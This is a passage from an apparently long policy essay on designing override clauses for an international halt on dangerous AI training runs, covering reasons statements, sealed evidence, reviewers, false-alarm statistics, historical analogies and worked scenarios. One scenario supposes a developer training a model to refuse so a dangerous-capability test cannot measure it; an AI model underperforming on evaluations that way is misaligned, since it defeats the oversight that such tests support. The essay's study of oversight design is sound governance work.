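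| Part of the statement | Empty wording | Wording that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The model exceeded the threshold. | It scored 62%, and the trigger is 50%. |
| Why the result is mistaken or tolerable | The council considers the risk manageable. | 100 questions had leaked. The score on the other 200 is 46%. |
| Safeguards | Appropriate measures are in place. | Two-key custody of the weights, no deployment and a compute allowance of 5%. |
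| Dissent | Some members disagreed. | Three members object that 46% is too close to the trigger and that few of the 200 questions cover the most dangerous steps. |
| What would reverse the decision | The council will monitor developments. | The run stops if the model scores 50% or more on 300 new questions by day 20. |

The last line is the most useful because it commits the council before anyone knows the result. The dissenters should write their own part, and the majority should have to answer it, as with OpenAI's dissent reports.

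The statement should also give the council's estimate, as a percentage, of the chance that the run is dangerous. A phrase such as "low risk" is too vague to be proved wrong. If the council estimates 2% in each of 50 statements, about one of those runs should prove dangerous. If follow-up tests find six, its estimates are too low. This check needs many overrides, so a council that rarely uses its power will learn little from it.

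A statement must also make clear whether members agree on the reason. Suppose 11 of the 15 members vote for release. Six of them think the test was wrong but would not trust the safeguards if it was right. The other five think the test was right but trust the safeguards. The four who vote against release think the test was right and do not trust the safeguards. The run resumes even though nine members think the test was right and ten would not rely on the safeguards.

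A clause could require eleven members to support the same ground for an override. The objection is that two grounds that are doubtful on their own can together justify one. If the test has a 40% chance of being right and the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, the chance of harm is 4%, provided the two are independent. Members should be able to adopt this combined argument as their common ground, but they should have to publish both figures.

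The clause should also exclude some reasons. The German court ruled that parliament may not use emergency borrowing to fund general policies just because the borrowing limit is suspended. An AI clause could exclude the developer's lost revenue or the mere fact that a rival is ahead. Members might still vote to override for those reasons and write down others, so the exclusion works only if the evidence for the stated reason must be enough to justify the override.

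Urgent cases need a shorter procedure. In the earlier hospital example, the council could release the model on the basis of a one-page statement that names the purpose, the safeguards and an end date 72 hours away. Extending the release beyond that date would require the full statement, a new vote and review. Without those steps, the council would write most of its reasons after committing itself, when people tend to be defensive.

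### Handling secret evidence

The best evidence about a dangerous model may be unsafe to publish. Readers could learn how to make a weapon from a full account of why the model failed a biological weapons test, and details of its skill at cyberattacks could reveal unfixed software flaws.

The council can divide the statement into a public part and a sealed annex. The public part would give the score, the type of ability, the ground for release, the safeguards and the dissent, but leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The annex would contain the test questions, the model's answers and the security arrangements. On the day of the vote, the council would publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short string computed from the file that lets anyone with access to the annex check later that nobody has altered it.

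A *cleared reviewer*, an expert with permission to see the secret material, would then check that the annex supports the public part. Britain has used a related arrangement since the late 1990s. In some national security cases, lawyers called special advocates see secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. After seeing the evidence, they usually need permission to communicate with that person about the case, which makes it hard to challenge details that only that person could contradict. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that people in detention cases must still learn enough about the allegations to answer them. An AI clause should set a similar minimum for the public part, or officials could move anything embarrassing into the annex.

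The reviewer might have five working days to accept the statement or return it with written objections, with the halt continuing until then. The council could revise a rejected statement and vote again, with another reviewer chosen by lot. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the run should stay stopped while a replacement takes over. Otherwise a government could get the run restarted by delaying the reviewer's access or withdrawing her clearance.

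This gives an unelected expert considerable power. A reviewer who fears blame for a disaster may find fault with every statement, which would keep safe runs stopped. Limiting her to the "plausible and tenable" standard and publishing her objections, with secret details removed, both help.

Finding reviewers whom rival governments trust would be harder. The United States is unlikely to let a Chinese expert read how an American model breaks into computer systems, and China would not simply take an American reviewer's word. Experts from third countries could examine the annex in a secure room in the developer's country and take no copies. They would still need to run their own tests, because a reviewer who sees only the developer's file can confirm little more than that it is consistent.

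### Who can hide behind the reasons

Specific reasons make it easier to assign blame. If the council lets a halted run resume because 100 test questions leaked, and the model later scores above 50% on new questions, everyone can see which judgment was wrong and who signed it. If members say only that they weighed all the circumstances, they can later claim that some other circumstance changed.

But a statement of reasons can also protect the members who sign it from blame. They can say that they followed the technical body's analysis and that the reviewer approved the statement, so three groups share responsibility and each can blame the others. The public part should therefore identify who supplied each finding, and members should sign to confirm that they have read the annex. The reviewer's approval should state that it covers only the adequacy of the reasons, so that members remain responsible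 for the decision to release.

How much requiring reasons affects routine overrides depends on whether someone reads the statements and can reject them. Without review, the first statement takes work and later ones become boilerplate, much like the reasons doctors type to dismiss drug alerts. Repeated wording alone does not prove that a statement is empty. Bailey introduced his letters of September 2025, December 2025 and April 2026 with the same sentence, but he went on to discuss new facts in the April letter. A reviewer should check whether the reasons would apply equally well to any other halted run, because such reasons don't explain why the council is releasing this one.

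Review can become a formality too. If reviewers accept 40 of the council's statements in a row, the statements may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. The technical body could check by occasionally slipping in a test statement with a serious flaw, such as a safeguard that the annex shows is missing, and recording how often reviewers catch it.

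## Keeping the override from becoming routine

Reviewers who approve one override after another may be right every time, because even a good test gives mostly false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models (45) and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones (95). The trigger fires 140 times, but only 45 of those cases, or 32%, involve dangerous models.

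In general, let *d* be the share of models that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous models the test catches and *f* the share of safe models it wrongly flags. The share of firings caused by dangerous models is then *dc*/(*dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*). The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Firings | Share that are real | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
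| None | 140 | 32% | 5 |
| Only 1% of models are dangerous | 108 | 8% | 1 |
| The test wrongly flags only 1% of safe models | about 55 | 83% | 5 |
| A halt requires failing two independent tests | 50 | 81% | about 10 |

A council that judged all 140 cases correctly would release 95 runs, and its members could get into the habit of voting for release without reading the case. There is about a one in seven chance that the first five firings are all false, and a member who always votes for release will be right about two times out of three. If the whole council does this, it will also release the 45 dangerous runs. Assuming again that a dangerous release does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, releasing every run does as much harm as 900 needless stops, while never overriding would cause only 95 needless stops.

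### When the trigger is at fault

Hospital software warns doctors when a drug they order may interact with another. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 79.8% of these warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90%.

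Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which experts judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. In one of them, 82% of overrides of duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of interaction warnings were. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 warnings about 20 drugs and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose warnings doctors often dismissed, so the figure for all warnings is probably higher.

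False alarms are mostly a problem with the trigger, but they also lead to bad overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false warnings can make doctors dismiss alerts out of habit and miss the real ones. An AI council would see far fewer alarms than a doctor does and would vote on each one, so the number of alarms should matter less, but it could still learn to distrust a test that is wrong two times out of three.

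China's stock-market circuit breaker was an even worse trigger, because it helped cause the falls it was supposed to calm. From January 1, 2016, a 5% move in an index of large Chinese companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Traders who saw the index nearing a limit rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed the index down further. It fell past both limits on January 4, the first trading day of the year, and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

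The regulator was right to suspend a rule that was making the problem worse. An AI rule could do the same if one failed test halted every large run in the world, because developers who heard rumors of a bad result would hurry to finish their own runs before the halt. A halt that covers only the model that failed gives other developers less reason to rush.

### When the override costs nothing

In 1995 the US Congress passed a law requiring the American embassy in Israel to move from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem by May 31, 1999. Missing the deadline would block half of a State Department budget for buildings abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Jerusalem*. The president could suspend that penalty for six months at a time to protect national security.

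From the late 1990s, presidents of both parties waived the Jerusalem Embassy Act's limitations twice a year, which makes roughly 40 waivers over about 20 years. President Trump signed one in December 2017 even though he had just announced that the embassy would move to Jerusalem. He signed another in December 2018, seven months after the embassy opened there, because the ambassador still had no official residence in the city, as Jewish Virtual Library's *After Recognition Trump Required to Use Waiver to Delay Moving Embassy* (2018) explains. *Memorandum on Suspension of Limitations Under the Jerusalem Embassy Act* (Trump, 2018), the waiver itself, states only that the suspension is necessary for national security and leaves the details to a report to Congress.

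The trigger worked, since nobody could doubt where the embassy was. If Congress really meant to force the move, the fault was in the override. Each waiver needed little more than the president's signature, like the yearly renewal of a US national emergency, and the law did not limit the number of waivers. Presidents may have had good diplomatic reasons for waiting, but the clause did not require them to show that anything had changed since the last waiver.

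The automatic spending cuts in the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 were even easier to avoid. The president's budget office keeps running tallies of how new tax and benefit laws affect the deficit. If a tally shows a net cost for the coming budget year when Congress ends its yearly session, the president must order the cuts. No president has ever had to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Between 2010 and 2025, 82 laws kept some or all of their own effects off the tallies, and five laws reset the balances to zero. Together these laws removed $17.07 trillion from the ten-year tally.

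The latest reset followed the tax and spending law of July 2025, which by one estimate added $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. In November Congress set both tallies to zero (Lynch and Saturno, 2026) in the bill that ended a government shutdown. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* estimated that the reset avoided cuts of about $165 billion. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) showed no balance that would require a cut.

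The reset needed 60 votes in the Senate. Congress put it in a funding bill because that bill had to get 60 votes anyway, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*. This is another reason to require a separate motion for each override.

The override was part of the problem here too, because a single sentence in a new law could cancel the rule's effect on that law. Some exclusions were reasonable. About $2 trillion of the ten-year total was for declared emergencies, most of it in the pandemic year of 2020. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget also credits the law with keeping many costly bills from coming up. But the cuts would have been so large that few in Congress can have expected them. For the 2025 law, the formula required $415 billion in cuts in one year, more than all the spending that the rule allowed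 to be cut.

This law's trigger never fired, so anyone who judged the law by counting overrides would mistakenly conclude that its record was perfect. An AI monitor would make the same mistake if it counted only halts and ignored the models the council had excused from testing.

### When each waiver justifies the next

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, past rubber seals called O-rings. In 1985, after engineers found that a seal had burned through on an earlier flight, NASA's booster manager had placed a launch constraint on later flights, which meant that no shuttle could fly until NASA fixed the problem or he formally waived the constraint. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger.

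In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers followed NASA's procedures. When seals came back damaged, engineers studied the damage and concluded it was an acceptable risk. At the next review, that much damage counted as normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance."

The danger behind the constraint was real, so the mistake was overriding it. Each safe return seemed to justify the waiver, but a short run of successes proves very little. If every waived flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, there would still be a 53% chance of six safe flights in a row. Challenger also launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and cold made the seals less flexible, so the earlier flights were a poor guide to that one.

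Precedent can also outlast the officials who set it. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, mention that after Chile's government broke its budget rule in 2009, the next administration continued to ignore it. Precedent also shifts blame onto members who vote no. If a council has released nine runs on similar evidence, the developer of the tenth will ask why it is being treated worse, and members will have to explain a refusal but not an approval.

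### When people plan on the next waiver

A developer that expects an override can lose most of its reason to prepare for the test. Suppose a halt would cost it $1 billion, and better safeguards would cut the chance of a halt from 30% to 10%. If halts stand, the safeguards are worth up to $200 million to the developer. If the council overrides nine halts in ten, that value falls to $20 million. Developers will then spend less on safeguards, more models will fail, and the council will face more requests for overrides. A developer may also order chips and promise customers a launch date, which makes the next halt more expensive and the lobbying against it stronger.

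Congress routinely overrode automatic cuts to doctors' fees. A 1997 law set a spending target for doctors' services under Medicare, the US health program for older people. If spending exceeded the target, a formula called the sustainable growth rate cut the fees for later years. Congress let a 4.8% cut take effect in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws that Congress then passed from 2003 to April 2014 to set further cuts aside. Some of these overrides lasted up to two years and others only a month. Three times in 2010, an override expired before Congress passed the next one, and Congress had to fix the last gap retroactively.

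Each override made the next cut harder to accept. The formula was supposed to recover overspending through later cuts of up to 7% a year, but the backlog soon became too large to recover within ten years. From 2006, Congress therefore wrote into each override that the following year's fees would be set as if the override had never happened. Each override then set up a sudden drop in fees, which reached 27.4% for January 2012. Doctors could reasonably expect Congress to prevent a cut that large.

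Official forecasts had to assume that the cuts would happen, so abolishing them looked very expensive. The estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years fell from $273 billion in July 2012 to $138 billion in February 2013, mainly because doctors' services were costing less than expected. Congress finally repealed the formula in April 2015, as described in Hahn and Blom (2015), *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)*.

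The main fault was the trigger, which responded to total spending but cut every doctor's fees, so doctors who ordered few tests lost as much per service as those who ordered many. The design of the overrides then made a bad rule harder to repair. But replacing the trigger did not end the habit of overriding. Congress had overridden the new fee schedule several times by 2023, according to *Testimony of Joe Albanese* (2023).

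An AI council should be careful about requiring developers to make up later for the computation they use during a suspension. If developers come to owe several years' worth, everyone will expect the council to waive the requirement.

### How much an exit should cost

Making an override burdensome discourages casual use, but if it is too burdensome a government may leave the treaty instead. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models this trade-off with two countries that have agreed to keep their trade barriers low. Each faces pressure from its own industries to raise them, and neither can predict how strong that pressure will be next year.

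Let *B* be what a country would gain this year by raising its barriers, and *k* the penalty for using the escape clause, such as compensation to the other country. The country can keep its promise, break it temporarily and accept the penalty, or break it without accepting the penalty, which ends cooperation for good. Let *K* be the penalty at which the last two options are equally attractive.

The agreement lasts if *k* is no higher than *K*. The country then keeps its promise when *B* is less than *k* and pays to escape when *B* is greater. Suppose *K* is 20 and the pressure in three successive years is worth 2, 6 and 30.

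| Price of escape (*k*) | Pressure of 2 | Pressure of 6 | Pressure of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10 | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise | Escapes |
| 25 | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise | Quits |

If the penalty for using the override is 1, the agreement survives but achieves almost nothing. If it is 25, the agreement works well until the first severe shock, and Rosendorff and Milner show that such a shock will come eventually. The best penalty is in between. It has to be lower if governments care little about the future, because they have less to lose by quitting.

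A country accepts this penalty voluntarily, to show that it intends to resume cooperating. An international body only has to confirm that the country followed through. This suits an AI treaty because no council could force the United States or China to pay a fine.

Trade history supports the claim that governments prefer easier exits. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation. Governments used it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. By contrast, they imposed duties on imports they considered unfairly cheap, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. In the 1990s negotiators banned one of the informal ways around the clause and made the clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of each use. An AI override that is too hard to use would likewise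 push members toward rewriting the rule.

Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties often have no temporary escape clause, and they suggest that unexpected domestic pressure matters less in arms control. An AI halt also concerns security, but it would stop work at some of the world's most valuable companies, so governments would probably face the kind of pressure that trade agreements create.

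*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) shows why an escape clause can fail if using it carries no penalty. When only the government knows how much political pressure it faces, it can always claim that the pressure is exceptional, so the looser limit meant for emergencies applies all the time. The paper finds that either a payment to the other country or a waiting period before the government may use the clause again can solve this. The WTO has such a waiting period, equal in length to the previous use of the clause.

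The comparison with trade is weaker on compensation. A country that raises one tariff can lower another to make up for it, but nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe in this way. An AI council should require a concession large enough to discourage bad requests, but should not treat it as compensation for the harm.

### How strict to be when penalties are weak

Halac and Yared study how tight a budget limit should be when society has only weak penalties for breaking it. In their model, the government knows how urgently it needs to spend but the public does not. The government also cares more about spending now than society would like. Any penalty hurts both the government and the public.

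They find that a government should face either no penalty or the largest one available, because smaller penalties do harm but make fewer governments obey the limit. If the available penalties are weak and the shocks that would cause a breach are relatively unlikely, the best limit may be one that the government sometimes breaks. Otherwise, society should choose a limit that the government will always obey.

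A simplified example shows why. Suppose a tight limit is worth 10 units more than a loose one in a year when the government obeys it, and 50 units less in a year when the government breaks it and takes the penalty. The tight limit is better only if the government breaks it in fewer than one year in six.

The full condition compares the value of letting different governments borrow more. Let *θ* be the size of the shock, *F*(*θ*) the chance of a shock no larger than that, and *f*(*θ*) the corresponding probability density. Let *β*, between 0 and 1, measure how much weight the government gives the future compared with society. The social value of more borrowing at shock *θ* is

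*Q*(*θ*) = 1 − *F*(*θ*) − *θf*(*θ*)(1 − *β*).

Some limits are loose enough that a government would obey them whatever the shock. Let *θ*c be the shock at which it would freely choose to borrow exactly as much as the tightest of these limits allows. Society should avoid breaches altogether if the integral of *Q*(*θ*) − *Q*(*θ*max), from *θ*c to the largest possible shock *θ*max, is zero or more. If it is negative, a tighter limit with occasional breaches is better. This result holds for many common distributions of shocks, but not all.

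Rosendorff and Milner favor a moderate penalty, which seems to conflict with Halac and Yared's model. The difference is that a country can leave the agreement in Rosendorff and Milner's model, whereas a government cannot escape the penalty in Halac and Yared's. A treaty council should therefore probably impose a moderate penalty, while a national regulator can impose a heavy one on a company that has to obey its laws.

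Halac and Yared's case for tolerating breaches is weaker for AI. In their model, a government breaks the limit when extra spending is most valuable to society, so the breach does some good. A government may be most tempted to release an AI model when a rival is ahead, but a rival's lead is not evidence that the model is safe. Halac and Yared also find that stronger penalties justify a tighter limit and make breaches rarer. This finding applies better to AI, so a council that gains new inspection powers should consider lowering its threshold.

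### Caps, costs and compulsory revision

The simplest remedy is a cap on suspended days, such as 90 per developer in any 12 months, with a matching cap on computation. But developers may come to treat the 90 days as an entitlement. The cap can also penalize developers for bad luck. If the test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, a developer that submits ten safe models has a 26% chance of at least two false alarms. Suspensions should therefore not count toward the cap if follow-up tests show they were justified. Nobody should be able to exclude any other suspensions, or the cap will end up like the pay-as-you-go tallies.

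A waiting period has a similar drawback, because a real emergency might arise during it. The clause could allow an exception for an unrelated emergency, but not for a second request on the same grounds.

Requiring compensation makes each override cost the developer money. For example, the developer could pay into a fund for better tests and get the money back if its model proves safe. But the payment may be too small to deter a rich developer, and if the council that approves overrides depends on the fund for its budget, it would have a reason to approve more of them.

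Added inspection is a better kind of burden, because it bothers the developer of a safe model much less than one with something to hide. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a version of this in trade, where governments can set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but have to verify their circumstances before exceeding it.

The council has to learn more from the inspection than it did from the original test. Suppose a halted model takes a second, independent test that is exactly as accurate as the first, and passes. In the example, 4.5 of the 45 dangerous models and 85.5 of the 95 safe ones would pass on average. The chance that a passing model is dangerous is 4.5 out of 90, or 5%, the same as before any testing. If a dangerous release does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, a 5% risk is still slightly too high to justify release.

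Repeated overrides can also require the council to review the trigger. For example, after three overrides on the same ground within a year, the council could have 60 days to revise the trigger or vote that it is sound. If the council misses the deadline, it should lose the power to override on that ground until it acts. That would keep some safe runs stopped, but letting the trigger lapse instead would reward members for stalling.

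Revision can help a great deal. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center where staff received 48 alerts per admitted patient, 92% of them insignificant. A redesign cut alerts by 75%, and more doctors accepted them. But the 2024 review of drug alerts found that override rates stayed high even after hospitals cut alerts sharply, so reducing the number of alerts does not guarantee that staff will pay more attention to those that remain.

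The larger risk is that the council lowers the override rate by making the test too easy to pass. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the share of safe models wrongly flagged from 10% to 2%, but also cuts the share of dangerous models caught from 90% to 70%. The trigger then fires 54 times instead of 140, and 65% of those firings are correct. The record looks much better, but the test misses 15 dangerous models instead of 5. Developers could even seek overrides to force such a revision.

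The clause should trigger a revision of the test only if follow-up results show that most of the overrides were right. If most were wrong, the council should instead tighten the conditions for an override. Before adopting a new test, the council should run it on saved copies of models already known to be dangerous and explain any that it misses.

### What a monitor can check

Publishing the share of firings that the council overrides would make a drift toward routine override easier to notice. But the share can be misleading, because the right level depends on how many alarms are false. In the example, two councils could each release 95 of the 140 halted runs and publish the same override share of 68%, even if one judged every case correctly and released no dangerous runs while the other picked runs at random and released about 30 dangerous ones.

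The share is even less reliable when the trigger rarely fires. If it fires only ten times, a council that never makes a mistake would still have about a one in three chance of overriding at least eight. Researchers have the same difficulty with drug alerts, where Ray and Wilson (2026) found that the criteria for deciding whether doctors have alert fatigue are poorly defined. A published target would also tempt members to refuse deserving requests to keep the share low.

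The best check compares the share of dangerous runs that the council released with the share of safe runs it released. If the two are about equal, its decisions are no better than chance. This comparison needs follow-up tests, which may take months, so a monitor should also look for earlier signs.

| Warning sign | How to check it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The council releases runs that failed badly as often as runs that barely failed | Compare override shares at different test scores | Leaked questions inflated the high scores |
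| Votes come sooner and sooner after a halt | Compare the time of each vote with the time members first opened the evidence | The technical body has become faster |
| Developers promise launch dates that leave no time for a halt | Compare contracts and chip orders with testing dates | The developer has good reason to expect a pass |
| The trigger fires less often as models become more capable | Run an older version of the test on new models | Developers have improved their safeguards |
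| More models skip the test | List every exemption and who approved it | The exempt models are small |

Each sign has an innocent explanation, so it should lead to an audit, not an automatic penalty. The monitor needs its own access to test scores and exemptions, because a council that routinely overrides halts is unlikely to look for the evidence.

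## Drafting a combined clause and testing it

The clause itself has to make overrides hard to repeat, because a monitor can only report that they have become routine. The closest existing model is an oil treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, which oil-importing countries signed in 1974 after an Arab embargo. If the group's supplies fall by 7% of normal consumption, the treaty's secretariat makes a finding, and members then have to cut consumption and share oil. The governing board has up to eight days to vote by special majority to cancel the measures, delay them or apply only part of them. A simple majority can reverse that override at any time. The council that oversees the ban on chemical weapons has a similar rule. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, most decisions of substance need two thirds of the council's votes, but stopping a challenge inspection,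 which one country demands of another, needs three quarters.

In the oil treaty, countries have another 15 days to act after the eight-day review, so measures can take 23 days to start, which would be far too slow for a training run. An official history by the IEA, the agency that runs the treaty, says the secretariat's finding was meant to start oil sharing "without a prior political decision." But members did not activate the sharing system in the crisis of 1979–81, and they improvised a response to the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Carbon Pulse's *IEA members to release record emergency oil stocks* (2026) reports that members agreed unanimously in March 2026 to the largest release of emergency oil so far. A shortage below 7% would not have met the formal trigger, so this history doesn't prove that the trigger failed. But it suggests that governments in a hurry prefer a simple decision to an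 elaborate procedure, which is a reason to keep an AI clause short.

### An illustrative clause

Suppose the 15-member council has three blocs of five members each.

1. A run stops as soon as an approved laboratory records a test result above the limit. It also stops if the developer or its government delays a test by more than 72 hours. Challenging the result does not restart the run.
2. Members who want an override publish a draft statement of reasons by day 7, together with their opponents' objections. The council votes by name on day 10, even if nobody has drafted a statement.
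3. Ten members, including at least two from each bloc, can suspend the halt for 30 days. The suspension covers one named run and allows 5% more computation than the run has already used. The weights stay in custody, and nobody may use the model except for purposes the council lists. The suspension begins when a reviewer accepts the reasons, normally by day 17.
4. Twelve members can renew the suspension once, for 30 days and half the compute allowance.
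5. No developer may have more than 90 suspended days in any 12 months.
6. After a second override under the same test within 12 months, the council has 60 days to correct the test or vote that it is sound. If it misses the deadline, it cannot override halts under that test until it acts.
7. Loosening the test or declaring a result invalid takes 12 votes. A halted run that passes the corrected test can resume without an override.
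8. The council immediately publishes the names of members who vote for an override. It publishes the names of the others when follow-up tests end, or after a year at the latest.

Line 1 makes stopping the default and removes a government's reason to keep inspectors out. Line 2 makes members write their reasons before they commit and gives outsiders three days to find mistakes.

Under the earlier voting assumptions, the bloc condition in line 3 cuts the chance of a ten-vote override from 65% to 22% when blocs vote together, but only from 40% to 39% when members vote independently. Line 4 doesn't need to repeat the condition, because any 12 of the 15 members include at least two from each bloc. Halving the allowance limits the total extra computation to 7.5%.

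Line 5 allows a developer one renewed suspension and one more of 30 days. Two overrides in a year may mean the test is bad or the council is lax, and line 6 requires members to decide which. Without line 7, ten members who fell short of the 12 votes needed to renew a suspension could rewrite the test instead. Under line 8, refusals can be traced as fully as approvals, though not as quickly.

All these numbers are assumptions, and they are meant to be varied. If the test rarely gives false alarms, the first vote could require 12 members. On a council of two, renewal would be no harder than the first release.

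The next four cases use invented votes, so they can expose weaknesses in the procedure but cannot show how often those weaknesses would matter.

### A faulty test

A grading program counts refusals as correct answers, so a harmless model scores 61% on a test with a limit of 50%. The run stops on day 0, and the developer finds the error on day 3. Eleven members accept the developer's explanation. The other four suspect that the developer trained the model to refuse so that the test couldn't measure its ability.

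The council votes 11 to 4 for release on day 10, the reviewer accepts the reasons on day 17, and the run resumes until day 47. Meanwhile, the same error halts another developer's model on day 20. The council votes to release that model on day 30. This is its second override, so the council has until day 90 to deal with the test. On day 47 the first run gets 11 of the 12 votes it needs for renewal and stops again. A better test on day 75 shows that the model is harmless. One of the four members who had voted against release changes her mind, the council corrects the grading program, and the run resumes for good after 45 idle days in total.

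Most of the blame falls on the technical body that wrote the grading program. Once their names become public, the members who voted no will have to explain the 28 days after the suspension ended. The clause failed here because 11 of the 15 members knew the test was broken but could not fix it. A drafter could let ten members correct grading errors, but developers would then describe every objection as a grading error.

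### A real danger under commercial pressure

In this case the model really can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer has already sold access to it, and its government has invested public money in the company.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials handled a similar conflict. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals had used a government-backed model for cyberattacks. Acting against the model's developer meant admitting a failure of governance and moving against a strategic asset. The players also had no reliable way to assess the model independently, so they depended on the developer's account of the risks.

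Under the clause, the run stops before any minister has to act against a national champion. On day 2 the developer produces a study to support its claim that its safeguards are sufficient. On day 10 nine members vote for release, five from the developer's bloc and four from another. The override fails because it is one vote short and has no support from the third bloc. The developer's government then offers two members of that bloc early access to the model, and on day 40 a new vote succeeds with 11 in favor. If the reviewer finds the safeguards plausible, the run resumes on day 47 and stops again on day 77, when the developer cannot get a twelfth vote.

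The developer has gained 5% more training and still can't sell the model, so the clause has limited the damage. But someone could steal the weights during those 30 days, or the host government could seize them. The 11 members who voted for release would then share the blame with the developer. The clause also doesn't prevent the developer from asking for a new vote every week until two members give in, so it should require new evidence for a repeat request.

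### A rival outside the agreement

Suppose a halt stops the leading developer's run on day 0, and on day 5 members learn that a country outside the treaty has bought enough chips to catch up. RAND has run exercises on a comparable shock, in which China announces a $200 billion push to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, while an American company claims to have built it already. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players often favored investing more and relaxing energy regulations. Girven reports that across six runs of the exercise, players also needed credible technical verification and a way to act quickly. The European exercises also introduced a rival, a model that anyone could download, and officials lost their leverage over the first developer.

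On day 10, ten members vote to release the halted run, including two from each bloc. They do so because of the rival, but the council's rules don't allow an override statement to use that as a ground, so they cite the developer's safeguards instead. On day 17, the reviewer rejects the statement because its reasons would apply to any halted run. On day 20, the developer's country gives notice that it is leaving the treaty.

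The length of the notice period now matters more than the voting rule. Finke (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026) recommends four months, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data center has taken so far. A rival that began building on day 5 would have little or no time to overtake the departing country before the notice expired around day 140. Finke assumes the rival hasn't built its data center yet. If it has, four months may be intolerable, and the departing country could restart the run in open breach of the treaty.

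People in the departing country will blame the reviewer and the members who voted no if the rival gets ahead, and other countries will blame the government that left if the restarted run does harm. The clause could fail in this case because it seems to offer a frightened government only waiting or leaving, even though line 3 also lets the council list defensive work as a permitted use and set the training allowance to zero. The United States did something similar after ordering Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Mythos 5 first returned only to approved government organizations and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyberdefense program. A limited release could help a country defend its networks, but it would do little about a rival's economic or military lead.

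The problem may take time to arise. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### A dispute over whether the trigger fired

Suppose the limit is 50%, and one approved laboratory scores a model at 51% while another scores it at 48%. The developer's government insists the limit was never crossed. If each test has 300 questions, its standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, so both results are consistent with the same ability. Another test of that size probably wouldn't settle the argument. Reducing the margin of error to one point either way, with 95% confidence, would take about 9,600 questions.

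Under line 1, a single approved result above the limit stops the run on day 0. Seven members vote for release on day 10, and the halt continues. The government gains nothing by prolonging the dispute, because the run stays stopped in the meantime.

Exercises suggest why the rule should settle this question beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which players advised the US president about a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and they wanted faster technical analysis and a plan written in advance. The European officials, who had no agreed thresholds, spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Neither set of exercises compared groups that had such rules with groups that didn't, so the evidence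 is only suggestive.

The laboratory that recorded 51% will take most of the blame, though it can reply that it followed a fixed procedure. Line 1 is weak because it lets the strictest laboratory decide whether a model is halted. If three laboratories test every model and each independently flags 10% of safe models, 27% of safe models will be halted. The government could also claim that the laboratory was never properly approved, so the treaty's main text should list the laboratories or say exactly who approves them.

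The opposite problem is a laboratory that fails to report a dangerous result. The oil treaty addresses this by letting any country request a finding. If the secretariat doesn't make one within 72 hours, the question can go to the governing board, which can start the measures by simple majority. The process takes at most nine days. An AI clause could include the same procedure, with the run stopped while the council decides.

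### The same cases under simpler clauses

A much simpler clause would let any eight members release a run permanently, with no waiting period. Another would require all 15 members to agree. A third would end every halt after 30 days unless ten members voted to keep it. The table shows when the run resumes if members hold the same views as before.

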